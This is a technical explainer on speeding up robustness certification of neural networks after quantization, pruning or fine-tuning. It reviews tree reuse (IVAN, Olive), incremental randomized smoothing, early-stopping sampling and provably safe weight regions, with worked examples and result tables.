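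Skipping failed nodes saves less than half the work, because a tree with n leaves has 2n − 1 nodes. Larger savings require a smaller tree. IVAN therefore measures how much each split raised the lower bound in the worse of its two branches. If the increase was small, IVAN deletes the split, discards one branch and moves the other up into its place. In the example, it removes the split at the root, so three leaves remain and the work falls to three calls. If one of these leaves fails on the new network, the verifier splits it again, giving priority to splits that worked well on the old network.

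Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on five image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons, quantized to 16-bit and 8-bit integers. The baseline ran branch and bound from scratch, using a linear-programming solver on a 64-core processor. The table shows IVAN's speedup in total time on the queries that the baseline also solved.

| Network | 16-bit integers | 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 |
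| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 |

The paper reports a geometric mean of 2.4 for these classifiers, though the ten figures in the table give about 2.2. The same calculation gives 2.9 for 16-bit integers and 1.6 for 8-bit ones. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights more, so the old tree fits less well.

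Most of the time saved came from a few hard queries. On the fully connected MNIST network at 16 bits, one query took 75.54 seconds from scratch and 1.73 seconds with IVAN, which is 43 times as fast. The old tree for that query had 345 nodes, and after pruning only 14 cases needed checking. Another 83 queries had a speedup of less than 1.2 times or none at all, but together they took 16 seconds.

IVAN also works with verifiers that split the input range instead of the ReLUs. On ACAS-XU, a set of 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its geometric mean speedup was 3.8x.

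In a stress test, Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to a fixed percentage. With 2% changes, IVAN was 1.29 to 1.97 times as fast as verification from scratch. With 5% changes, it was faster on four of the five networks, but by less than 10% on three of them. On the fifth, the convolutional MNIST network, it ran at 0.57 times the baseline speed. With 10% changes, it was slower on four of the five.

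For updates to the last layer alone, the paper proves how large a change the old tree can tolerate. When the property compares two classes, the condition is

size of the change ≤ m / (√2 × H).

Here m is the lowest lead that the old tree proved, H is the greatest length of the vector of hidden values entering the last layer, and the size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. With m = 0.6 and H = 10, the limit is about 0.042. IVAN is useful only for changes beyond this limit, because the old certificate carries over to smaller changes by the margin rule.

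### How much of a real certification run this saves

A speedup of 2.4 on solved queries produces a smaller speedup over a whole certification run, because some queries still time out. Melis and colleagues spent up to 37 of their 73 hours on images that the verifier never settled. If those images still timed out and the other 36 hours shrank to 15, the run would take 52 hours, an overall speedup of 1.4. IVAN settles a few queries on which the baseline times out, so the true speedup could be slightly higher.

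The baseline also matters because FANC and IVAN extend older verifiers rather than α,β-CROWN, which gets much of its speed from graphics processors. An operator who still uses a slow verifier might gain more by switching to a faster one than by reusing saved trees. In principle, the trees could also guide a faster verifier, but the gain might be smaller because each avoided call would have taken less time.

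IVAN also treats quantization purely as a change in the weights, so its proofs cover a network with rounded weights in exact arithmetic. The operator still has to account for any rounding of the values passed between layers.

### Looking for failures first

If the updated network is not robust at some input, a single counterexample settles the query. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, presents Olive, a 2025 tool that uses the old tree to decide where to look. Olive gives priority to leaves that are deep in the tree and to those with low bounds on the old network. A deep leaf involves less approximation, so a counterexample found there is more likely to be real, and a low bound means the old network came closer to failing. One version always follows this order, while a balanced version also spends some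 time on lower-priority leaves in case the old tree is misleading.

The tests used 1,445 queries, each limited to 1,000 seconds, on 15 quantized or pruned versions of five networks. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the queries hard by choosing perturbation sizes that gave most of the old trees 100 to 500 nodes, so the results don't describe a typical test image. On 14 of the 15 versions, at least one form of Olive had a higher average speedup than IVAN. The largest gap was on a small MNIST network with 12% of its weights pruned, where Olive was about 35 times as fast as branch and bound from scratch and IVAN was 2.3 times as fast.

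Nearly all of this advantage came from queries with counterexamples. On queries that ended in a certificate, Olive and IVAN took about the same time, as expected, because a proof has to cover every leaf regardless of the order in which the verifier visits them. Compared with IVAN, Olive thus helps an operator reject a bad update faster but does not speed up certification. The gain in rejecting updates may be smaller in practice, because an attack run before verification, like the one Melis and colleagues ran, would find many of the same counterexamples without a tree. IVAN also settled more of the queries on which branch and bound from scratch had timed out. On one CIFAR-10 network with 1% pruning, for example, it settled 17, while the two versions of Olive settled 12 and 7.

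Both tools failed abruptly when the pruning went further. The table gives average speedups over branch and bound from scratch on two CIFAR-10 networks.

| Weights pruned | Base network: IVAN | Base network: balanced Olive | Deeper network: IVAN | Deeper network: balanced Olive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.79 | 2.85 |
| 1% | 1.73 | 2.86 | 1.78 | 3.40 |
| 3% | 1.69 | 2.71 | 1.84 | 2.85 |
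| 7% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 12% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At a speedup of 0.07, a query that takes one minute from scratch takes about 14 minutes with the old tree. This may be because the pruned networks needed far fewer splits, while the tools still had to work through a hundred or more old cases. That would also explain why IVAN and Olive slowed down equally, since the order of the cases makes no difference to a proof. If so, a quick safeguard would be to run the bounding procedure once on the unsplit query before opening the old tree.

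The limit varies between networks, since the MNIST networks still gained at 7% and 12%. But developers who prune to save computation often remove half the weights or more, as Xu and Singh did, and neither tool has shown a gain near that level. FANC, however, did report gains on heavily pruned networks. When a template doesn't fit, FANC wastes only a quick comparison, whereas a bad tree makes the verifier check many unnecessary cases.

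### Why learned conflicts do not survive an update

Branch and bound also produces conflicts, combinations of ReLU signs for which the verifier has shown that no allowed input breaks the property. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store these conflicts and use them to skip cases in later queries on the same network. A logic solver checks each new case against the stored conflicts and can also deduce the signs of further ReLUs. The method made the Marabou verifier up to 1.9 times as fast.

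A conflict from an earlier query can be reused only if the later query's input region lies inside the earlier one and every output it counts as a failure also counted as one in the earlier query. For example, when an operator searches for the largest radius at which an image is robust, a conflict found at radius 0.1 also holds at 0.05, because every input within 0.05 is also within 0.1, but one found at 0.05 might not hold at 0.1.

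Elsaleh and colleagues also require both queries to concern the same network, because a conflict recorded for one network may no longer hold after its weights change. Suppose x lies in [0, 1], one ReLU receives x − 0.8, and another receives 0.5 − x. The two inputs can never both be positive, so the verifier records a conflict. If an update changes the first input to x − 0.4, both are positive whenever x is between 0.4 and 0.5. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip this range and could certify a network that fails there.

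IVAN avoids this danger because it reuses only the list of cases and proves each one again for the new weights. A conflict, by contrast, saves time because the verifier does not check the case again. Conflicts can still help after an update if the operator runs several related queries on the new network, but the verifier has to learn them from scratch.

### Bounding the gap between two versions

Differential verifiers bound the difference between two networks' outputs more tightly than verifying each network separately would. Suppose the old network computes 2x and the new one 2.1x, with x in [0, 1]. Bounding each network separately gives [0, 2] and [0, 2.1], and subtracting these ranges shows only that the difference lies between −2 and 2.1. A verifier that tracks the difference itself, 0.1x, finds that the outputs never differ by more than 0.1.

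ReluDiff was an early tool of this kind. It tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer and splits the input region when the bound is too loose. Its successor, NeuroDiff, scales better, according to Ugare and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues mention a method by Eleftheriadis and colleagues that uses a logic solver to check more exactly whether two networks are equivalent. VeryDiff, a newer tool by Teuber and colleagues, is designed for large input regions.

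A bound on the difference can save many verification runs if it covers a region containing many certified inputs. By the margin rule, a bound of 0.1 preserves every certificate in that region with a margin above 0.2. Computing a bound that covers only one image's certified ball still takes a verification run, so it may save little.

The old run must also have proved margins large enough to be useful after an update. Branch and bound normally stops as soon as every case has a positive lower bound, so the proved margin may be tiny even if the true one is large. An operator who expects frequent small updates could set the verifier to prove a margin of, say, 0.2 instead of zero. The first run would take longer and leave some images uncertified at that margin, but later updates could reuse more of its certificates.

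Differential verification and tree reuse can also work together. Ugare and colleagues suggest using IVAN to speed up complete differential verification when an operator compares one network with several altered copies.

### Which updates qualify

Published speedups are easy to misread, because half of these methods were tested on new queries and half on new weights.

| Method | What it reuses | What changed in the tests | Baseline | Speedup |
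|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared certificates | Templates | Query | No reuse | Up to 2.9 |
| FastCert | Templates | Query | Templates at fixed layers | 1.13 on average |
| Learned conflicts | Ruled-out combinations of ReLU signs | Query | Marabou without reuse | Up to 1.9 |
| FANC | Templates | Weights | DeepZ | Median of 1.55 (quantized) and 1.48 (pruned) |
| IVAN | Tree of cases | Weights | Branch and bound from scratch | Geometric mean of 2.4 (image classifiers) and 3.8 (ACAS-XU) |
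| Olive | Tree of cases, in a chosen order | Weights | Branch and bound from scratch | From 1.7 to 36 on average, depending on the network and update |

Only FANC, IVAN and Olive provide evidence about updated models, and all three require the new network to have the same architecture as the old one. If the layers differ, the new network has no ReLUs that match the conditions in the old tree and no layer where the old template fits. If the same architecture is fully retrained, the old tree still covers every case, but its splits will probably be poorly suited to the new weights.

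A proof can be reused within one architecture only if the weights change little. Quantization to 16-bit integers is the best candidate for tree reuse, followed by quantization to 8-bit integers and pruning of up to about 3%. Fine-tuning on new data is a more common update, but the main results for these tools come from quantization, pruning and random changes. Ugare and colleagues argue that changing every weight by 2% at random disturbs a network more than practical fine-tuning does. If they are right, proofs should be reusable after light fine-tuning, but long fine-tuning on very different data could change the weights much more.

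After an update, an operator can test whether reusing the old trees is faster than verifying from scratch by trying both methods on perhaps 20 of the harder images, then use the faster one for the rest. This requires the first certification run to save its trees, since recovering them later means repeating the run.

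## Re-certifying a smoothed classifier with fewer samples

Randomized smoothing leaves a record of votes that can be reused, rather than a tree of cases. Each vote is the class the model predicted for one noisy copy of an input. If the new model would predict the same class for almost all of those copies, the operator can check a sample of them and carry over most of the old certificate. Ugare and colleagues used this idea in a method called incremental randomized smoothing (IRS).

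### How IRS works

While certifying the original model, the operator stores four things for each input: the top label, the lower bound on its share of the votes, the random seeds that generated the noise, and the model's answer on every noisy copy. After an update, the steps are:

1. Regenerate some of the noisy copies from their seeds, perhaps 10,000 of the original 100,000, and run the new model on them.
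2. Count the copies on which the new answer differs from the stored one.
3. Turn this count into an upper confidence bound, ζ, on the disparity (the probability that the two models answer differently on a noisy copy of this input).
4. Subtract ζ from p, the old lower bound on the top label's share.
5. If p − ζ is above one half, certify the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p − ζ). Otherwise abstain.

The old model doesn't have to run again, so the check is twice as fast as with fresh noise. The seeds took up less than 2 MB in the largest test.

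The subtraction in step 4 follows from a short argument. Suppose the new model gives a noisy copy some label other than the old top label. Then either the old model also gave it another label, or the two models disagree on that copy. The probability that at least one of these happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, so

1 − new share ≤ (1 − old share) + disparity,

and therefore

new share ≥ old share − disparity.

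Nothing in this argument depends on the weights or the architecture, so it holds for any two classifiers.

Both bounds come from samples and can be wrong. If each fails with probability at most 0.001, the chance that at least one fails is at most 0.002. This holds even if the two errors are related, so the same noisy copies can be used for both estimates. If an operator screens 20 compressed versions against one old run, the chance that any of the bounds on a given input is wrong is at most 0.001 + 20 × 0.001 = 0.021. The stored noise must not be used to make the new model. If developers fine-tune on the same noisy copies, the measured disparity may be too low.

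### What a given disparity does to the radius

The table shows the effect with σ = 1.

| Old lower bound on the share | Bound on disparity | New lower bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 1.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | None |

The new model may still be robust on the last input. IRS subtracts every disagreement, including those where the new model switched to the top label. If 10% of the votes change, half toward the top label and half away from it, the top label keeps its 60% share and a fresh run could certify the input.

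### Why a small disparity takes few copies to measure

The error in estimating a proportion q from n copies is roughly proportional to √(q(1 − q)/n), so it is largest when q is one half and about five times smaller when q is 1%. Ugare and colleagues calculate that, for the same precision and confidence, an estimate takes 216,900 samples if the true proportion is 0.5 but only 41,500 if it is 0.05. Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that when q is very close to zero, the error shrinks even faster as n grows, in proportion to 1/n. If two models agree on all n copies, the 99.9% upper bound on their disparity is about 6.9/n, or 0.007 for 1,000 copies.

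Suppose σ is 1 and the top label won 90,000 of 100,000 votes under the old model, which gives a lower bound of 0.897 on its probability. If the label also wins 90% of the votes under the new model, a fresh run with 1,000 copies certifies a radius of about 1.1. The radius from IRS depends on how many of its 1,000 answers differ from the stored ones.

| Disagreements in 1,000 copies | Bound on disparity | Radius from IRS |
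|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 1.14 |
| 30 | 0.051 | 1.02 |

A fresh run needs about 10,000 copies to reach 1.23, while IRS needs only a tenth as many if agreement is perfect. With that smaller sample, IRS loses its advantage at a disagreement rate of about 1.2%. With 10,000 copies, the threshold falls to just under 0.4%, because the fresh estimate is more precise but IRS still subtracts the whole disparity.

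IRS also doesn't help when the top label's share under the old model was close to 1, because a fresh estimate of such a share is already precise. The method therefore switches to ordinary smoothing of the new model when the old lower bound on that share exceeds a threshold. The best thresholds in the tests were 0.99 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for ImageNet.

### Timings on quantized and pruned networks

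Ugare and colleagues certified 500 images from each data set with σ = 1 and 100,000 copies per image. They then quantized the networks to 8-bit integers and compared IRS with fresh runs that reached the same average certified radius (ACR). For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the time fell from 2.91 hours to 0.71, a speedup of 4.1. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, it fell from 27.82 hours to 22.45, a speedup of only 1.24. At a higher ACR, the ImageNet time fell from 53.93 hours to 40.58. These figures exclude the first model's certification, which both approaches need. The saving at any particular radius could be larger or smaller. The ratios are more informative than the hours, which are long partly because the 8-bit networks ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics card.

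A second set of tests used 10,000 copies for the original model and 100 to 1,000 for the altered one. The table gives the average speedups for the same two architectures.

| Data set and noise | 16-bit floating point | 5% pruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.83 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 3.02 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 1.63 |
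| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, σ = 2 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.01 |

IRS gains more with stronger noise because fewer inputs then have a share close to 1. It gains less with heavier pruning because the disparity grows. On ImageNet, the average bound on the disparity was about 0.02 after 10% pruning and between 0.07 and 0.09 after 20%, where IRS was usually slower than certifying from scratch. For quantized networks, the average bound was 0.01 or less. The lowest averages, 0.006, are close to the lowest bound that 1,000 copies can give, so the true disparity may have been smaller.

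Using more copies per image can raise or lower the speedup, depending on how similar the models are. On a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1, increasing the number of copies in the original run from 10,000 to a million, and in the later runs proportionally, raised the speedup for 8-bit integers from 2.65 to 5.85. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer digits of precision, the speedup fell from 2.41 to 1.25.

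In all these tests, the new model used at most half as many copies as the original. When Ugare and colleagues raised that share, IRS stayed ahead of a fresh run up to 70%. At 75% and above, the fresh run certified a larger ACR than IRS could reach. IRS is therefore better suited to screening several compressed versions than to certifying the one to be deployed. The chosen version is worth a full run, which gives larger radii and new votes to store.

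### Several updates in a row

If each version is compared only with the one before it, the disparities can add up. When versions 0 and 2 disagree on a noisy copy, version 1 must disagree with at least one of them. Two updates with disparities of at most 1% each can therefore produce a disparity of up to 2% between versions 0 and 2.

For an input with an old lower bound of 0.90, σ = 1 and a 1% bound on the disparity at each update, the certified radius shrinks from 1.28 to 1.04 after five updates, 0.84 after ten and zero after 40. The error probabilities also add up, reaching 0.011 after ten updates.

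Comparing every version with the original is better, and it takes no extra work because the original's answers are already stored. Changes that cancel each other out no longer count twice, and the error probability for any one version stays at 0.002. If the tenth version differs from the original on at most 3% of the copies, the radius is 1.13 instead of 0.84.

Even so, a model that keeps changing will eventually differ too much from the original, and the operator then has to renew the stored votes with a full run. A sensible time to do this is when the measured disagreement reaches the level at which fresh sampling gives equally large radii, about 1.2% for 1,000 copies in the earlier example.

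### Fine-tuned and retrained models

Ugare and colleagues tested IRS only on quantized and pruned models, and nobody seems to have published a test on fine-tuned or retrained ones. The theorem covers them, but the saving depends on the disparity, and two separately trained networks could easily disagree on more than 1% of noisy copies. A lightly fine-tuned model is more likely to have a small disparity with the original. Estimating the disparity by running 1,000 stored copies of each of 50 images through the new model takes 50,000 runs, half the number needed to certify a single image with 100,000 copies.

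The closest published test changes a classifier's text prompts. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns an image and a written description of each class into lists of numbers called embeddings, and picks the class whose embedding best matches the image's. Rewording the descriptions therefore produces a new classifier, although the image network stays the same. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) adapted IRS to this case in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*. On ImageNet, the adapted method ran at 0.94 to 1.68 times the speed of a fresh run, a much weaker result than for most quantized networks. They note that IRS normally assumes the two models' outputs differ by no more than about 1%.

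Storing the image embeddings worked far better. The image network hadn't changed, so Nirala and colleagues could save its output for every noisy copy and repeat only the comparison with the new descriptions. This was 46 times as fast as a fresh run. It also computes the new classifier's actual votes, so there is no disparity to subtract.

The same trick should work for any update that retrains only the last layers of a network, but it needs much more storage. If each embedding is 512 two-byte numbers, storing the embeddings for 100,000 noisy copies takes about 100 MB per image, or 1 TB for 10,000 images. Nirala and colleagues also tried replacing the stored embeddings with a fitted normal distribution, which was 137 times as fast, but this approximation sometimes overstated the radius.

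### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

After a full retraining or a change of architecture, the old votes are probably useless, but the operator can still avoid drawing 100,000 copies for every input, for example by fixing a smaller number. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* argues that a hundred to a thousand times fewer copies can be enough with minimal loss, though using 1,000 copies could lower certified accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points. The paper applies smoothing to models that generate text and uses a second model to determine which answers count as the same, so replacing that second model also changes the certified system.

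Another option is to stop sampling once the required radius is settled. Voráček does this with confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the operator checks them. An ordinary confidence bound would not stay valid if the operator checked it repeatedly and stopped at the first good result, because each check adds another chance of getting that result by luck.

One version tests each possible value of the top label's share with an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit and bets at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most one in a thousand. The procedure rules out a value once its gambler reaches 1,000 units, and stops when all the remaining values lie on the same side of the required share.

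On CIFAR-10, this method needed an average of 531 noisy copies per image to decide whether a radius of 0.5 could be certified, compared with 1,976 for an earlier method that tries a series of fixed sample sizes. At radius 2, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623. An input very close to the threshold can still take tens of thousands of copies, and the result is only a yes or no at the chosen radius.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) timed the betting method against standard smoothing in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. The betting method took 1.2 seconds per image instead of 9.8 on CIFAR-10, and 24.9 instead of 123.5 on ImageNet. For networks trained with noise, its certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of standard smoothing's at every radius. Early stopping needs no earlier model, so it is the natural default for any large update.

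Voráček regards IRS as a separate line of work, and the two methods could be combined. Suppose σ is 1 and the application requires a radius of 1, so the top label needs 84.1% of the votes. If the old lower bound on that share was 0.897, about 120 copies without a disagreement are enough to confirm the radius for the new model, while a fresh run at 90% of the votes needs about 350. If the old lower bound was 0.85, confirming the radius takes about 800 copies and a fresh run more than 8,000, so old votes save the most samples for inputs that only just passed. These figures assume a sample size fixed in advance; a sequential test would need somewhat more.

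### Predicting the certificate instead of sampling

Several methods from 2026 avoid most of the sampling, but their guarantees are weaker and a model update affects them differently.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares from the unaltered image, and a calibration step then lowers the predictions to allow for errors. The method runs this network once per image instead of classifying 10,000 noisy copies. The share of images it classified correctly with a positive certified radius was within 0.84 percentage points of standard smoothing. But the main results use a confidence level of 75%, so the radius could be overstated for up to a quarter of inputs, compared with one in a thousand in Cohen and colleagues' set-up.

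The second network also imitates one fixed classifier, so it has to be rebuilt whenever that classifier is updated. Each rebuild takes 10,000 noisy copies of every training image. The method saves work only after 50,000 to 100,000 certified inputs, or about 200,000 compared with a method that already adapts the number of copies. An operator who updates the model every week would need to certify at least that many inputs a week to benefit.

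ProxC (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*) takes less computation to rebuild. It runs the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled inputs and uses the results to set a threshold on the model's confidence. Each later input then needs 51 noisy copies instead of 2,000, with 50 used to choose its label and one to decide whether to approve it. Recalibrating on 500 inputs takes a million model runs, which the method saves over roughly the next 500 inputs.

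On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ProxC approved 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing. At radius 0.5 the gap was wider, 29.0% against 54.7%. Running the full procedure on every rejected input closes the gap at radius 0.14 but raises the average to 829 runs, leaving a 2.4-fold speedup.

ProxC guarantees only that, averaged over inputs, an attack changes the answer and still gets approved in at most 5% of cases. The rate can be higher for a particular class, and the threshold needs recalibrating when the data drift. An average guarantee may be acceptable for monitoring or for deciding which inputs to certify in full, but ProxC's approval does not certify an individual input.

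Lin and colleagues' own method should not be used for certificates. It approximates the network near the input and draws its samples from the approximation, so the confidence bound applies to the approximation and not to the network's votes. On CIFAR-10, its reported certified accuracy at radius zero is 85.4% for a network trained without noise, while direct sampling gives 8.4% for a network trained the same way. Direct sampling with 100,000 copies measures the votes accurately, so a gap that large almost certainly comes from the approximation.

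## Keeping updates inside a region already proved safe

Before an update, the operator can prove that a whole region of weights around the current model meets the robustness requirement, then keep the update inside that region. Any weights that training produces there will already meet the requirement. Proof reuse, by contrast, starts only after the update is finished, when the operator may find that the new model has lost its robustness.

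Suppose a model multiplies its input x by a single weight w, currently 1.5, and the output must be at least 1 whenever x is between 0.8 and 1.2. The smallest output comes from x = 0.8, so the requirement holds if w is at least 1/0.8 = 1.25. If retraining produces a weight of 1.4, the operator can accept it without further checks. If it produces 1.1, the output at x = 0.8 would be 0.88, which is below 1, so the operator moves the weight to 1.25, the nearest safe value.

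### Searching for a large region

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to neural networks. It defines a safe region, called a locally invariant domain, as a connected set of weights that contains the current ones and in which the average value of a chosen penalty, such as the error rate on an earlier task, never exceeds a limit δ. If the current weights meet the limit, they form a safe region by themselves, but that region allows no update, so the aim is to find the largest one.

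Finding the largest safe region is intractable if the region can have any shape, so the method uses boxes, which give each weight its own lower and upper limit. A box cannot express a trade-off between weights. If the requirement is w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and the current weights are (1, 1), the box from 0.5 to 1.5 in both weights is safe, but it leaves out (0.2, 1.4), which is also safe. A zonotope can have slanted sides, so it could follow the boundary of the safe region more closely. The paper mentions zonotopes but works out the method only for boxes.

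To check a box of weights, the verifier runs interval arithmetic with a range for every weight. It counts a test input as correct only if the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class. The share of inputs that pass is a lower bound on the accuracy of every network in the box. The check takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary run of the network.

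The search for a large box maximises

size of the box + λ × (δ − upper bound on the penalty),

where λ is a price for breaking the limit. A primal-dual algorithm alternates between two steps. One adjusts the sides of the box to increase the total, and the other raises λ if the box breaks the limit or lowers it if there is room to spare. Both steps follow gradients, and accuracy has no useful gradient because it changes in jumps. The search therefore uses the probability that the network assigns to the right class. This is only a stand-in, so the verifier checks the finished box again using actual accuracy.

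The largest box is often not the most useful one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the boxes that left the most room for learning a second task appeared early in the search. Later, the boxes grew mainly along weights that hardly affect the output, while influential weights got very narrow ranges. They therefore save boxes at regular intervals, certify each one, and use whichever best suits the next round of training.

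### Clipping, and several tasks in a row

Projection moves proposed weights to the nearest point in the region. If the region is a box, this means clipping each weight to its limits after every training step. The guarantee depends only on where the weights end up, so it holds for any training method and any new data, including data an attacker has chosen.

If a model learns several tasks in sequence, its weights have to stay in the intersection of all their regions. Suppose a second task requires the output of the one-weight model never to exceed 1.8 for the same inputs. The largest output comes from x = 1.2, so w can be at most 1.5. The first task requires w to be at least 1.25, so both requirements hold when w is between 1.25 and 1.5. A third task that needed w to be at most 1.2 would be incompatible with the first.

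For boxes, the intersection takes the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits for each weight, so the allowed region can only shrink from one task to the next. An operator who has kept some data from the earlier tasks can avoid this by computing a new box around the current weights. The new box may extend beyond the old one.

### The correction for finite samples

A box that guarantees 95% accuracy on 1,000 test inputs does not guarantee 95% on future inputs. To allow for chance, the worst-case error rate on N held-out inputs has to be at most

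δ − √(log(1/β) / 2N),

where β is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong. With δ = 10%, β = 1% and 1,000 inputs, the correction is 4.8 percentage points, so the worst-case error rate on the sample can be at most 5.2%. With 10,000 inputs, the correction is only 1.5 points.

One correction covers every network in the box, because an input counts as an error if any of those networks might misclassify it. However, the held-out inputs must not have influenced the choice of box. An operator who uses the same inputs to choose among ten saved boxes should divide β by ten, which raises the correction for 1,000 inputs to 5.9 points. The correction also assumes that future inputs follow the same distribution as the sample, so data drift can invalidate the guarantee. A region that only preserves certificates on a fixed list of inputs needs no correction, because its guarantee doesn't extend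 to other inputs.

### Experiments on earlier tasks

The earlier method InterContiNet, from *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022), also uses boxes. It first trains the weights at the centre of the box, then shrinks their ranges from the widest allowed until the worst-case accuracy reaches a threshold. If a network scores 95.3% on the first task and the threshold is 95% of that, its accuracy on that task can never fall below about 90.5%. The guarantee applies to the training data and includes no correction for future inputs.

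The experiments split MNIST into five pairs of digits and trained a network on one pair after another, in three settings. In the easiest, the network is told which pair a digit belongs to. In the second, it isn't told the pair and only has to identify whether the digit is first or second in its pair. In the hardest, it has to choose among all ten digits. The table gives the average accuracy after training on the last pair. Learning without Forgetting, a method without guarantees, trains the network to keep giving its old outputs.

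| Setting | Plain sequential training | InterContiNet | Learning without Forgetting | Training on all data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair known | 96.3% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Position within the pair | 64.6% | 77.8% | 82.8% | 99.0% |
| All ten digits | 19.0% | 40.7% | 49.4% | 98.5% |

InterContiNet forgot much less than plain training, but in the two harder settings its accuracy was still far below that of a network trained on all the data. On CIFAR-10, with the task known, it reached 72.6%, compared with 93.0% for Learning without Forgetting.

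Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran similar tests and reported that InterContiNet's ranges often collapsed, while their own method kept more room for new tasks. For two MNIST tasks, their method took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the region, compared with 70 seconds for InterContiNet and 16 for plain training.

The region still made the second task hard to learn. In the ten-digit setting, accuracy on the second pair was only 20% with an ordinary box. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first pair raised it to 39%, because the other weights could then have wider ranges. Accuracy rose to 73% when the researchers used a sample of the second pair to choose which weights to leave free and froze the other 82.5%. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 15 to 25 points. Operators who can collect even a little data for the next update should do so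 before computing the region.

The tests on larger models constrained only a small part of the network. For CIFAR-10, the researchers kept a pre-trained network fixed after the first task and updated only the classifier on top. For hate-speech detection, they trained one linear layer on the outputs of large language models, then updated it on five other data sets. The updated layers kept useful guarantees on the original data, though they were sometimes slightly less accurate on the new data. A single linear layer is the easiest case, because its inputs are fixed and interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each class's lead over the others.

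*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies safe regions to reinforcement learning. In its Frozen Lake test, an agent must cross a small grid without stepping into holes, and the holes then move. For every square of the original grid where some move leads into a hole, the verifier must prove that the combined probability of the safe moves exceeds a threshold. With two safe moves, the threshold is 2/3, so at least one safe move has a probability above 1/3 and every unsafe move has a probability below 1/3. The agent's most likely move is therefore safe.

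After unrestricted retraining on the new grid, the agent chose a safe move on 88% of the old grid's dangerous squares, but only 10% of its journeys across the old grid avoided the holes. With updates kept inside the safe region, both figures were 100%, and the agent still solved the new grid every time. On larger grids, its performance on the new task fell slightly. The method is limited to small, discrete problems because it has to list every dangerous state.

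All these guarantees concern behaviour on unaltered inputs, namely the classifiers' accuracy on earlier tasks and the safety of the agents' moves. A classifier could therefore stay inside such a region and keep its guaranteed accuracy but lose all its robustness certificates. None of the experiments covers adversarial perturbations.

### Covering weights and inputs together

The method could in principle preserve robustness certificates too. The verifier would pass a range of inputs through the network together with the range of weights, and require the correct class to have the highest score for every combination of the two. Widening one range would then leave less margin for the other.

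The earlier linear classifier, with weights (2, −1), gave the input (1, 0.5) a score of 1.5 and a certified radius of 0.5. Suppose each weight can change by up to a. If the input is fixed, the lowest possible score is (2 − a) × 1 − (1 + a) × 0.5 = 1.5 − 1.5a, so the answer stays "yes" for any a below 1. If the answer also has to hold within a radius of 0.4, the worst input is (0.6, 0.9) and the lowest score is 0.3 − 1.5a, so a has to be below 0.2.

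| Required radius | Largest change to each weight, exact | The same, by the fast formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses the formula for multiplying intervals that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues chose for its speed. The formula is exact when the input is fixed but gives wider bounds than necessary when both factors vary. For example, it applies a decrease in the first weight to an input value of 1.4, although that value is 0.6 in the worst case. At the full certified radius, there is no room for any update. An operator who wants both robustness and room for updates therefore needs a model certified well beyond the required radius.

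Interval arithmetic gives much looser bounds in deep networks. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024), Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues show that its bounds are far from optimal even for purely linear layers, because of the wrapping effect. Suppose each layer rotates a pair of values by 45 degrees. The true set of possible values keeps its size, but the verifier encloses each layer's output in an upright box and passes that box to the next layer. Each box is 1.41 times as wide as the last, so after ten layers the box is 32 times too wide.

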